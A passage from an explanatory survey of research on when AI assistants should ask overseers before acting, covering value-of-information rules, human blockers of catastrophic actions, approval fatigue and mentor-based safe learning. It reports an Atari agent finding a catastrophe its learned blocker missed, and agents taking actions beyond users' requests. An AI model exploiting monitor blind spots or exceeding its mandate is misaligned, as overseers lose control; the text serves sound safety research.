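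In a version of one of their examples adapted to the folder, the assistant has two plans for clearing it, and both move files off the team's drive. One plan also rewrites links in other documents, and the other also uses space on a colleague's drive. There is a 0.5 probability that the overseer would allow the move, and a 0.6 probability for each of the other changes.

An assistant that starts with the permission it is most likely to get, such as rewriting the links, needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the move, it needs only 1.7, because a no rules out both plans at once. The study's simpler scoring rule finds the better order:

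score = P(yes) × share of obstacles that a yes removes + P(no) × share of plans that a no rules out

An obstacle is a minimal set of refusals that would block every plan. One obstacle is refusal of the move, and the other is refusal of both the links and the colleague's drive. The move scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the other two changes score 0.5 each.

In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, this rule and a slightly more elaborate one needed almost as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, working out the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question, and the two rules were much faster.

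Both studies assume that the user always answers correctly, that permission to change one feature reveals nothing about the others, and that the list of features is complete. If the list includes files' locations but not their modification dates, the assistant won't ask before overwriting the dates, which a court may need as evidence.

### When the test is on a person's body

Some preferences are hard to judge without real experience. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) studied people walking in a powered exoskeleton, a robotic frame that moves the wearer's legs, to learn which gaits each person liked. The 1,750 possible gaits varied in step length, step duration and two kinds of pelvis movement, and some could make the wearer feel unsafe.

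After each gait, the wearer rated it as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and could also compare it with the previous one. "Very bad" meant that they felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat it. The algorithm used these ratings to learn both what the person liked and what it should avoid. Before each trial it took 500 gaits at random and kept those for which:

estimated rating + λ × uncertainty > threshold for "very bad"

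It then chose the gait with the highest information gain. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.45, so the algorithm adds 0.45 times a gait's uncertainty to its estimate. If the threshold is 0, a gait with an estimate of −0.2 and an uncertainty of 1 has a total of 0.25, and the person may have to try it. A strict safe-exploration method would subtract the uncertainty term instead, giving −0.65, and would leave that gait out. Li and colleagues chose the more permissive rule because strict methods can be too cautious to learn much and an occasional bad gait is tolerable, which would not be true if a bad gait could break someone's leg.

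In simulations, lowering λ reduced the number of very bad gaits. With λ at −0.45, the algorithm predicted preferences among the acceptable gaits about as well as with no restriction, so the optimism may have been unnecessary.

Three people without disabilities tried 40 gaits each. In the final ten trials, the algorithm left out gaits it expected them to find very bad, and its predictions were mostly within one category of their ratings. All three strongly disliked the smallest pelvis movements but disagreed about step length and duration. Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions would require tests with people who have paraplegia, for whom the device was designed.

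*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) describes a more recent method that lets people report harm separately from their preferences. A person compares pairs of robot trials and can also mark a trial as a crash, which can mean a physical failure or something they never want to see again. The algorithm records that the crashed trial was worse than every successful one, including those the person never compared it with. This reduced crashes by 63% on artificial test problems, and the researchers also used it on three robots, including a quadcopter doing backflips. The method doesn't guarantee safety, and its definition of a crash excludes anything the system can't recover from.

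A separate label for harm is useful because people may prefer something unsafe. An overseer might choose the faster of two clean-ups without noticing that it deletes a file they need. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) makes the same point and uses both preference labels and safety labels, maximising what people prefer among the policies that the safety labels allow. Its method learns from recorded behaviour, so it doesn't need to run new tests.

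Comparisons alone also tend to hide how bad the worst outcomes are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* explains that a Bradley-Terry model learns the order of outcomes well but can misjudge their size. Suppose nine runs each cost 1 and a tenth costs 100, for an average of 10.9. A model that ranks the tenth run last but puts its cost at 3 estimates the average at 1.2. If the limit is 5, the policy passes even though its true average cost is more than twice the limit. Real accidents often produce rare, very large costs like this, because one collision can lead to several more. The paper proposes training the model to score unsafe behaviour well above the safety threshold, not just over it. This makes the estimated costs more realistic, and the method outperformed earlier ones on both safety and reward.

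### Letting a person block each action

A person can watch the AI and stop it from causing harm, instead of teaching it what counts as harm before it acts. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this with agents learning three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person saw each action before it took effect, replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalized the agent for trying it. The researchers then trained a second program, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over.

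"Trial without Error" uses catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each.

It was less successful in Road Runner, where the agent must not lose a life on the first level but could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating that level. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait to be killed in the top right corner, which the blocker didn't recognise as dangerous. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, a new blocker reduced the death rate to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth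 of the rate without oversight.

Agents that nobody blocked never stopped causing catastrophes, even though they received a large penalty for each one. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

The main obstacle is the cost in human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as:

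time = time per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the blocker

For Pong, the person had to watch for 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. The agent attempted a catastrophe every 166 observations, so the person quickly saw enough examples. A more careful agent, which attempted one every 100,000 observations, would have required 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it could fall from, they estimate at least a year.

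A modern blocker might learn from far fewer examples, but even if ten were enough, the careful agent would need more than nine days of supervision to learn one simple rule about where a paddle may go.

Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches danger or enters unfamiliar territory. The program that decides when to call would then have to detect every new kind of catastrophe, including those it has no examples of.

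## When is asking better than acting?

In the folder example, an answer that fully reveals the overseer's intent is worth 4.4 points, but the overseer pays for it in time and attention. If c is that cost, measured in the same units as the scores, the assistant should ask when:

value of the answer − c > 0

If the assistant's action is final, it should ask first when the loss from asking is below 4.4. Above that, it should archive at once, even though archiving is the overseer's first choice only 30% of the time. With several possible questions, it subtracts the loss from asking each one from that question's value, then asks the question with the highest result, provided that result is positive.

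The same comparison shows how sure the assistant has to be before it deletes without asking. If D has probability p, deleting scores 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100, while asking scores 10 − c. Deleting is better only when p is above 1 − c/110. The assistant therefore has to be more than 99.1% sure of D when c is 1, and more than 99.9% sure when c is 0.1. The earlier threshold of 0.95 was lower because that assistant could only delete or archive, not ask.

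### Why a confidence threshold falls short

A simpler rule is to keep asking until one hypothesis passes a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%, and then act on it. The table shows how much an answer is worth as D becomes more likely, while A and P stay in a three-to-one ratio.

| Probability of D | Best action without asking | Its expected score | Value of a fully revealing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
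| 0.60 | Archive | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.80 | Archive | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.90 | Archive | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.95 | Delete | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | Delete | 8.9 | 1.1 |

The answer is worth most, about 5.8, just before the assistant becomes 95% sure of D. At that point deleting is probably right but could be disastrous, while archiving is safe but probably second best. An assistant that asks only until it is 90% sure would already have stopped asking.

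The same threshold makes the AI ask too often when little is at stake. Suppose it has to write a summary, has no idea whether the overseer prefers a list or a table, and would lose 0.5 points by choosing wrongly. Its confidence is only 50%, but the overseer's answer would save it only 0.25 points on average.

Designers can tune a certainty threshold for each task, but the best setting also depends on the model and on whether users can correct its answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues fitted the threshold on a scale from 0, where all hypotheses are equally likely, to 1, where the model is certain. For Llama-3.1-70B, the best setting was 0.25 when the model's answer was final and 0.85 when users could correct it. For GPT-5.4-mini, it fell from 0.85 to 0.65 when users could correct the answer.

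*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules. In the paper's method, a language model estimates the value of a few closed questions by predicting how users with different intents would answer. It asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds a fixed penalty per question, and otherwise acts.

The researchers combined two guessing games with different stakes. Identifying one of 100 animals earned 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases earned 10. In one example, where each question took 0.05 points off the score, the new method stopped after eight questions about the animal. It was only 55% confident, but it valued another question at less than 0.05 points, and its guess was right. A rule of stopping at 90% confidence would have taken seventeen questions to reach the same guess. In the diagnosis, that rule would have stopped after nine questions with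 the wrong disease. The new method valued another question at 0.70 points, so it continued to the thirteenth, and by then it had changed its diagnosis.

Dong and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on predicting which of three flights a user would prefer and on shopping from requests with the details removed. By their count, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, using a threshold, and letting the model decide for itself. The comparison is demanding because the researchers picked the best alternative after seeing the results. The table gives Gemini's scores on the combined guessing games.

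| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative | What the best alternative was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | 90% threshold |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | 90% threshold |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | 50% threshold |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asking |

The last row shows that the rule can do worse than never asking. The rule always allows the model not to ask, so this shouldn't happen on average if the model estimates the values correctly. The model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

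The method is described as parameter-free, but someone still has to set the penalty for asking a question and the value of a correct answer. Those numbers are at least easier to discuss with an overseer than an entropy threshold.

### When the overseer can correct the action

So far the assistant's action has been final. Suppose instead that it archives the folder, tells the overseer, and can still delete the files or put most of them back if the overseer objects. Archiving is wrong under D and P, so the overseer has to correct it 70% of the time. If every correction leads to the right result and nothing is lost in the meantime, the two plans score:

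ask first: 10 − cost of a question

archive first: 10 − 0.7 × cost of a correction

Asking now is better only when the loss from a question is less than 0.7 times the loss from a correction. If a correction loses 2, the limit for a question is 1.4, compared with 4.4 when the action was final. If the assistant were 95% sure of A, the limit would fall to 0.1.

This depends on the overseer noticing. If they don't, the archive stays, and the assistant scores 4 under D or 2 under P. In the next table, a correction is again assumed to lower the score by 2.

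| Chance that the overseer notices | Asking wins if a question costs less than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.9 |
| 0% | 4.4 |

Any loss before the correction raises these limits further. If archiving under P would delay a colleague's work and cause a loss of 5, the expected loss is 0.5, so asking is worth 0.5 more. With deletion, the whole loss occurs before the correction.

### How REVOIR decides

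Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into a method for language models called REVOIR. It goes through four steps at each turn:

1. The model updates its weighted list of possible intents, which had five entries in the first experiment.
2. It proposes questions. For each one, it imagines how a user with each intent would reply, updates the weights, and estimates how good its response would then be. The average, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
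3. It drafts the response it would give now and scores it against every intent. If users can make corrections, it imagines those too, and adds the chance of a correction times the expected score afterwards, minus the correction's cost. The total is the value of acting.
4. It asks its best question if the value of asking is higher, and otherwise acts.

To save computation, the first experiment estimated the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the most likely intent. This assumes that the AI acts on the most likely intent, which a cautious assistant often doesn't do. In the folder example, the estimate is 40%, but archiving needs correcting 70% of the time.

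The first experiment used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A second language model played a user with one meaning in mind, and a language-model judge scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the experiment, the AI's answer ended the conversation, and in the other the user could correct it up to five times.

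Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. "Clarifications" includes both questions and corrections. For REVOIR and the information-gain version, messages had no length penalty up to 250 words for the AI and 125 for the user, and a growing penalty beyond that.

| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Clarifications, corrections allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.49 | – | – |
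| Fine-tuned to ask | 2.4 | 0.45 | 4.3 | 0.51 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| REVOIR with information gain instead of value | 6.9 | 0.52 | 8.1 | 0.57 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| REVOIR | 4.4 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 0.57 |

The scores are close together, and even a model that was shown the right answer and reworded it got only 0.62. The methods differed mainly in how they reacted to corrections. REVOIR asked half as many questions and let the user correct it instead, while every other method in the table took up more of the user's time. This happened at six of the seven word limits tested, but at the tightest limit REVOIR's total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

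With the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR's answers were also more accurate than those from step-by-step reasoning. When allowed to reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly than by any of the interactive methods, because it listed the actors from several versions of the film and the judge didn't penalise the extra length. An assistant can cover several interpretations of a question in one answer, but it can't carry out conflicting actions, such as deleting a folder and keeping it.

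The second experiment, ADAPT, put the AI in a text-based kitchen with more than 230 objects and told it to prepare breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the meal satisfied. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions |
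|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (ReAct) | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Fine-tuned policy (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |

REVOIR with examples beat the fine-tuned policy by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions. The results for new users are the fairer test, because for familiar users the examples in REVOIR's prompt included the profile of the person it was serving.

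REVOIR's success also depended on how it represented its hypotheses. These figures come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference. When REVOIR instead weighed complete sets of preferences, without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as step-by-step reasoning. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of penalizing questions, since the penalty for each was only 0.0005 on a scale where a perfect breakfast was worth 1.

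REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together, like the two "no" answers needed to justify deletion. It also can't freely mix questions with partial actions. In the kitchen, it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it couldn't begin with the eggs and ask about the drinks later.

All the users in both experiments were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made some of them inattentive, so that a fifth of their replies were like "whatever you think is right", and REVOIR still performed well. They also had nine people read finished conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, including some that conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.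 Real overseers may therefore accept mistakes that the simulated ones corrected, so acting first may be less safe than it looked in the experiment.

### What a question costs the overseer

REVOIR penalizes long messages, but length may not be what tires people. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had two professional annotators compare pairs of customer-service conversations. Each question counted as one unit of demand on attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. A question is avoidable if, for example, it asks a customer to confirm the only order they have.

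When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher burden score more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. The value of the questions alone predicted this almost as well (74%), while their word count did little better than chance (57%). The researchers had chosen pairs of similar length, which gave word count less chance to matter. Still, a pointless question seems to burden people more than a useful one of the same length, so an AI that misjudges the value of an answer misjudges both the benefit and the burden of asking.

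Zhang and colleagues then measured how much asking questions raised the reward of eight language models. Limiting the models to one, two or three questions per task reduced the attention their questions required by 73%, 52% and 36%. The models kept 86% to 94% of their reward, but they would have earned much of that without asking anything. They kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the reward that came from asking. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points out of 100 per unit of attention, so a limit of three is better only for someone who would give up more than that to save a unit.

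They also adapted Dong and colleagues' rule, but it did worse than simply limiting the number of questions. Under the same limit, three GPT models earned 4.5 fewer points when the rule chose what to ask. But this version measured how much an answer would raise the model's confidence in its leading interpretation, not how much it would improve the result. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against choosing questions by confidence than against choosing them by value of information.

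Treating every question as equally disruptive also ignores its timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that people take longer to recover from badly timed interruptions. The overseer in the folder example is in a meeting, so the same question may be much less disruptive in an hour.

### Overseers who approve without reading

Each question can also make later answers less reliable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Users accept 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands are probably safe.

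Tests with dangerous commands are more informative. According to the software vendor Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's data, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action approved about 40% of these extra actions. Some may have liked them, so an approval wasn't necessarily a mistake.

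Suppose the assistant asks, "Should I delete everything?" An overseer who wants deletion will say yes, but so will one who isn't reading. If 40% of overseers who don't want deletion would approve it anyway, a yes raises the probability of D only from 0.6 to 0.79. The assistant should still archive, so asking was a waste of time. A yes would justify deletion only if fewer than about one in twelve overseers who don't want deletion would approve it.

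Setting rules in advance did not solve this in Yan's study. One group decided beforehand whether the agent should always do things like spend money or delete files, never do them, or ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved even more of the unwanted actions than the people who reviewed everything.

Better prompts may help more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a string of small requests. For the folder,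 the AI could ask "Delete, archive or remove only the duplicates?", which the user can't answer with a reflexive yes.

The assistant can also save its questions for higher-impact or uncertain actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for sending only these actions to a person.

### Harm to others and unknown costs

The overseer's answer reveals what the overseer wants, but the action may also affect other people. Suppose the overseer has confirmed deletion, but there is a 20% chance that another team would lose work worth 30 points. Deleting then scores 10 − 6 = 4, no better than archiving. Asking the overseer again won't help unless they know about the other team, so the assistant may have to ask someone else. Yan's system for classifying agents' tools at least records whether an action affects only the user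 or also other people, which the assistant could use to decide when to look further.

The assistant may not know how much a question burdens the user, either. Zhang and colleagues assume that people value their attention differently and that this value can't be known in advance. Often the assistant doesn't need an exact figure. When its action is final, any burden between 0 and 4.4 leads to the same decision, and if the true burden is 5, asking is only 0.6 worse than archiving.

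A wrong estimate of the harm can do more damage. If an unwanted deletion really scored −1,000 instead of −100, and asking lowered the score by 1, the assistant would need to be 99.9% sure of D before deleting without asking. At its original belief, it would archive under either score if it didn't ask, so the question would still be worth 4.4.

### When acting is the better source of evidence

Acting first makes sense when the AI can undo the action, the overseer is likely to notice it, and correcting it takes the overseer little more effort than answering a question. Some users of agents already work this way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users check fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often when something looks wrong. However, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely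 exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small.

An AI can also learn something from a correction that its questions would have missed. If the assistant asks "Delete or archive?", the overseer picks one. If it archives the folder and the overseer writes back, "Put those back, the lawyers need them", the assistant learns of a hypothesis that wasn't on its list. It learns much less from silence. If the overseer has a 50% chance of noticing, hearing nothing after archiving raises the probability of A only from 0.3 to 0.46.

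The assistant can improve those odds by combining the two approaches. It can archive the folder and send one message: "I've archived the old project and can restore any file. Do you want me to delete it for good?" The overseer is then more likely to notice the change, and only has to answer if they want something else. The files are still there if they never read the message.

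## What can be guaranteed when one mistake is beyond repair?

An assistant that archives a folder and sends a message can correct a mistake by restoring the files. But it may clear thousands of folders over the years, and some instructions will require permanent deletion. Its overseer would like to know the chance that it ever destroys something it shouldn't. Most results in learning theory limit average losses rather than the chance of a single disaster.

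### Why a low average isn't enough

Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which here means how much worse it does than a reference policy over a whole run. The usual goal is for the average regret per decision to fall to zero as the number of decisions, T, grows.

Suppose that each of T decisions carries a 1/T risk of an irreparable mistake. The risk per decision is 0.1% in a run of a thousand decisions and 0.0001% in a run of a million, so the average vanishes. But the chance of at least one such mistake during the run is:

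1 − (1 − 1/T)^T ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

If each decision in a run of T decisions has a risk of 1/T, the total risk stays at about 63% however long the run is. The total risk falls towards zero in longer runs only if the risk per decision shrinks faster than 1/T. With a risk of 1/T² per decision, for instance, a run of a thousand decisions has a total risk of about 0.1%.

Standard algorithms also learn by trying things, which is dangerous when a mistake can't be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent has two actions, and one earns a point every round while the other ends all rewards forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, no algorithm can do well in both versions of this world. Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no such traps, or that the agent gets a fresh start after each attempt. Kosoy points out that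 algorithms designed for fresh starts eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Making survival the objective

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the agent's payoff in each round as its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, so a lost folder counts as well as a car crash. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs:

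payoff in round 1 × payoff in round 2 × … × payoff in round T

In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, an overseer who shows what they would do. The probability of getting through the whole run without an irreparable mistake is the product of the probabilities for each round. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of getting through the run minus its own. If the mentor's is 99.9% and the agent's is 99.4%, the regret is 0.005.

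Plaut and colleagues want this total to approach zero as T grows, which they call subconstant regret. This means that an agent set up for a longer run uses stricter settings from the start, and so has a smaller total risk. The agent doesn't become safer during the run, since risks only accumulate.

The agent never sees its payoffs. In real life one observes only whether a catastrophe happened, and by then it is too late to learn from it. The agent therefore has to learn from the mentor and apply that advice to similar situations. The model assumes that this works for situations that are close together:

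|payoff in x of the mentor's action for x − payoff in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

If L is 0.1 and two folders are 0.02 apart, following the advice for one when clearing the other changes the risk by at most 0.2 percentage points. The assumption behind this bound resembles SafeOpt's smoothness assumption, and a court order can make it false in the same way unless the distance measure accounts for the order.

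### Why a perfect mentor may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption and a mentor who never fails, an agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero. Their proof uses a world built to be as hard as possible to learn.

Every situation in this world is a point on a line divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The risk is greatest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges, so the safe action can differ from one section to the next without breaking the assumption about similar situations. Advice about one section therefore gives no information about the others.

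In a run of 100 million rounds, with a million sections and an L of 1, suppose an agent asks 10,000 questions. The wrong action's risk averages one in 4 million and never exceeds one in 2 million. The agent's questions cover at most 1% of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 49.5 million wrong choices. Its chance of getting through the run is about four in a million, while the mentor's is 100%.

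The proof works by choosing a number of sections between two extremes. With only 10,000, the agent could ask about them all. With 100 million, each mistake would carry so little risk that an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

### When the mentor's habits have a pattern

In that world, the mentor's choices follow a million independent coin tosses. A real mentor is probably more regular. For example, an overseer might archive every folder older than a certain age and leave the rest alone, so the assistant would have to learn only one number, the cutoff age.

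Learning theory measures how varied a class of policies is by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of choices. For the age rule it is one, because no cut-off would archive a newer folder and leave an older one. A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, bounds how many mistakes an opponent who picks the situations can force on a good learner. For the age rule it is infinite, because the opponent can keep picking ages close to the cut-off.

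Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the rate of asking both approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in one place. These are the conditions under which ordinary learning works when no mistake is fatal. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The agent makes a finite list of policies that approximates the mentor's class and gives them equal weight.
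2. In a small share of rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. In the other rounds, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action this policy proposes.
4. It takes that action only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks.

The weights limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the last step limits the risk from each disagreement. If n numbers describe each situation, the number of these mistakes over T rounds grows like T^(1/(2n+1)), but the maximum risk from each shrinks like T^(−2/(2n+1)), so the total risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)). With n = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent would make 100 mistakes with a risk of at most one in 10,000 each, or 1% in total. It would ask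 the mentor in about 10% of rounds.

The table shows how long a run must be for the bounds to guarantee the same 1% regret and 10% rate of asking in more complicated settings, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 10²² |
| 10 | 10⁴² |

At one decision per second, the second row would take more than 300 years. These are upper limits, and a real agent might do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

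The theorem suits an AI that is unsure what people want, because the algorithm never uses the payoffs. The same run therefore satisfies the bound for every definition of catastrophe that fits the assumption about similar situations. The assistant doesn't have to know whether losing a file or keeping it too long is the disaster, as long as the mentor avoids both.

### When actions change what comes next

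So far the agent and the mentor have faced the same sequence of situations. But in a real office, deleting a folder changes what the assistant can do next week. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments with infinitely many states, where some actions permanently remove options and nobody resets the agent. The agent now has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster.

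The result depends on a demanding definition of regret. Some earlier work compares the agent with the best it could still do from its current position. By that standard, an agent stuck in a permanent trap is doing well, because nothing it could do there would help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* instead compares the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place and acts separately. If the mentor earns a point every round and the agent falls into a trap on its first move, the agent's regret includes the points it misses in every later round.

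The proof starts with any ordinary learning algorithm that does well enough when mistakes aren't fatal. The researchers modify the algorithm so that it learns only from the rounds in which it asks the mentor, and they add a rule that it must ask in unfamiliar situations. Finally, they show that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier model must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. To prove this, they split the agent's shortfall into two parts: how much worse it acts in the states it reaches, and how much worse those states are than the mentor's. They bound the second part by using the earlier model's payoffs to represent the chances of moving from one state to another.

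The total shortfall is then at most T + 1 times the regret in the earlier model. Since that regret approaches zero, so does the average shortfall per round. The total shortfall and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which Plaut and colleagues call "only barely sublinear" when n is large. If ten numbers describe each state (n = 10), the rate of asking would fall to 10% after about 10²² rounds. They suggest that recorded examples could give the agent a head start.

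The algorithm ignores any reward the agent might observe, so it has no means of discovering a better policy than the mentor's.

### An agent that plans for the worst

Another approach doesn't need a measure of similarity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a pessimistic agent that assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world works and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then follows the policy with the best expected reward under the worst of these models.

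If D, A and P are the models in the folder example, an assistant with β = 0.5 would keep only model D, so it would delete everything. With β = 0.8, it would keep D and A. The worst-case scores under those two models are −100 for deleting everything, 2 for removing duplicates and 4 for archiving, so it would archive.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent also needs a mentor. In each round, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if the result exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero, the lowest possible value.

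Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one yields twice the reward, the agent learns to choose that one more often than the mentor does.

Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened. Suppose nobody has ever wiped the shared drive. One of the agent's models matches reality exactly, except that it predicts all rewards will stop forever once someone wipes the drive. This model and the true model have made the same predictions so far, so the ratio of their probabilities hasn't changed. If β is high enough, the model stays on the agent's list, and wiping the drive has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks something else or defers to the mentor.

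Nobody had to tell the agent that wiping the drive was dangerous. A model like this exists for every event that is simple enough for the agent's class of models to detect. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most:

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the weight of its pessimistic twin relative to it. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, β must be 99.99999% to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor lead for a while first would raise w, so a lower β would be enough.

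This reduces the missing-hypothesis problem by including almost every hypothesis, but the resulting agent is far too slow to use. Its models must include both the true world and the mentor's true policy, and a class of models broad enough to make that a safe assumption makes the calculations intractable. The performance results also guarantee only that the agent eventually matches the mentor, with no limit on how long that takes.

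Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, supply a rate and a simpler design. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible to receive a reward of −L. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it gives a probability of q to a future in which every reward is −L, the value it expects is at most:

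1 − (L + 1) × q

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value drops to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of such a future is always enough to trigger the handover.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent becomes competitive with the best of several mentors in all but about T^(2/3) of the first T rounds. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does. This holds with certainty, whereas Cohen and Hutter's version holds with high probability. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event, so avoiding a catastrophe that is hard to describe requires an extremely cautious agent.

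To learn from its mentors, the agent also hands them control at random moments, for longer periods as time goes on. With the schedule in the proof and a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each later reward worth 1% less than the one before, a mentor would be in control about 70% of the time near the millionth round, 26% near the billionth and 4% near the trillionth.

The agent isn't computable, and it can't tell good novelty from bad. If a task requires something that no mentor can do, the agent won't do it either.

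### Delegating whatever might be a trap

Kosoy's algorithm is much closer to something a computer could run, but it covers only a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how an advisor behaves. The advisor, who plays the mentor's part, must be "sane", meaning that they never take an action that destroys long-term value and that in every state they have at least a small chance of taking the best action.

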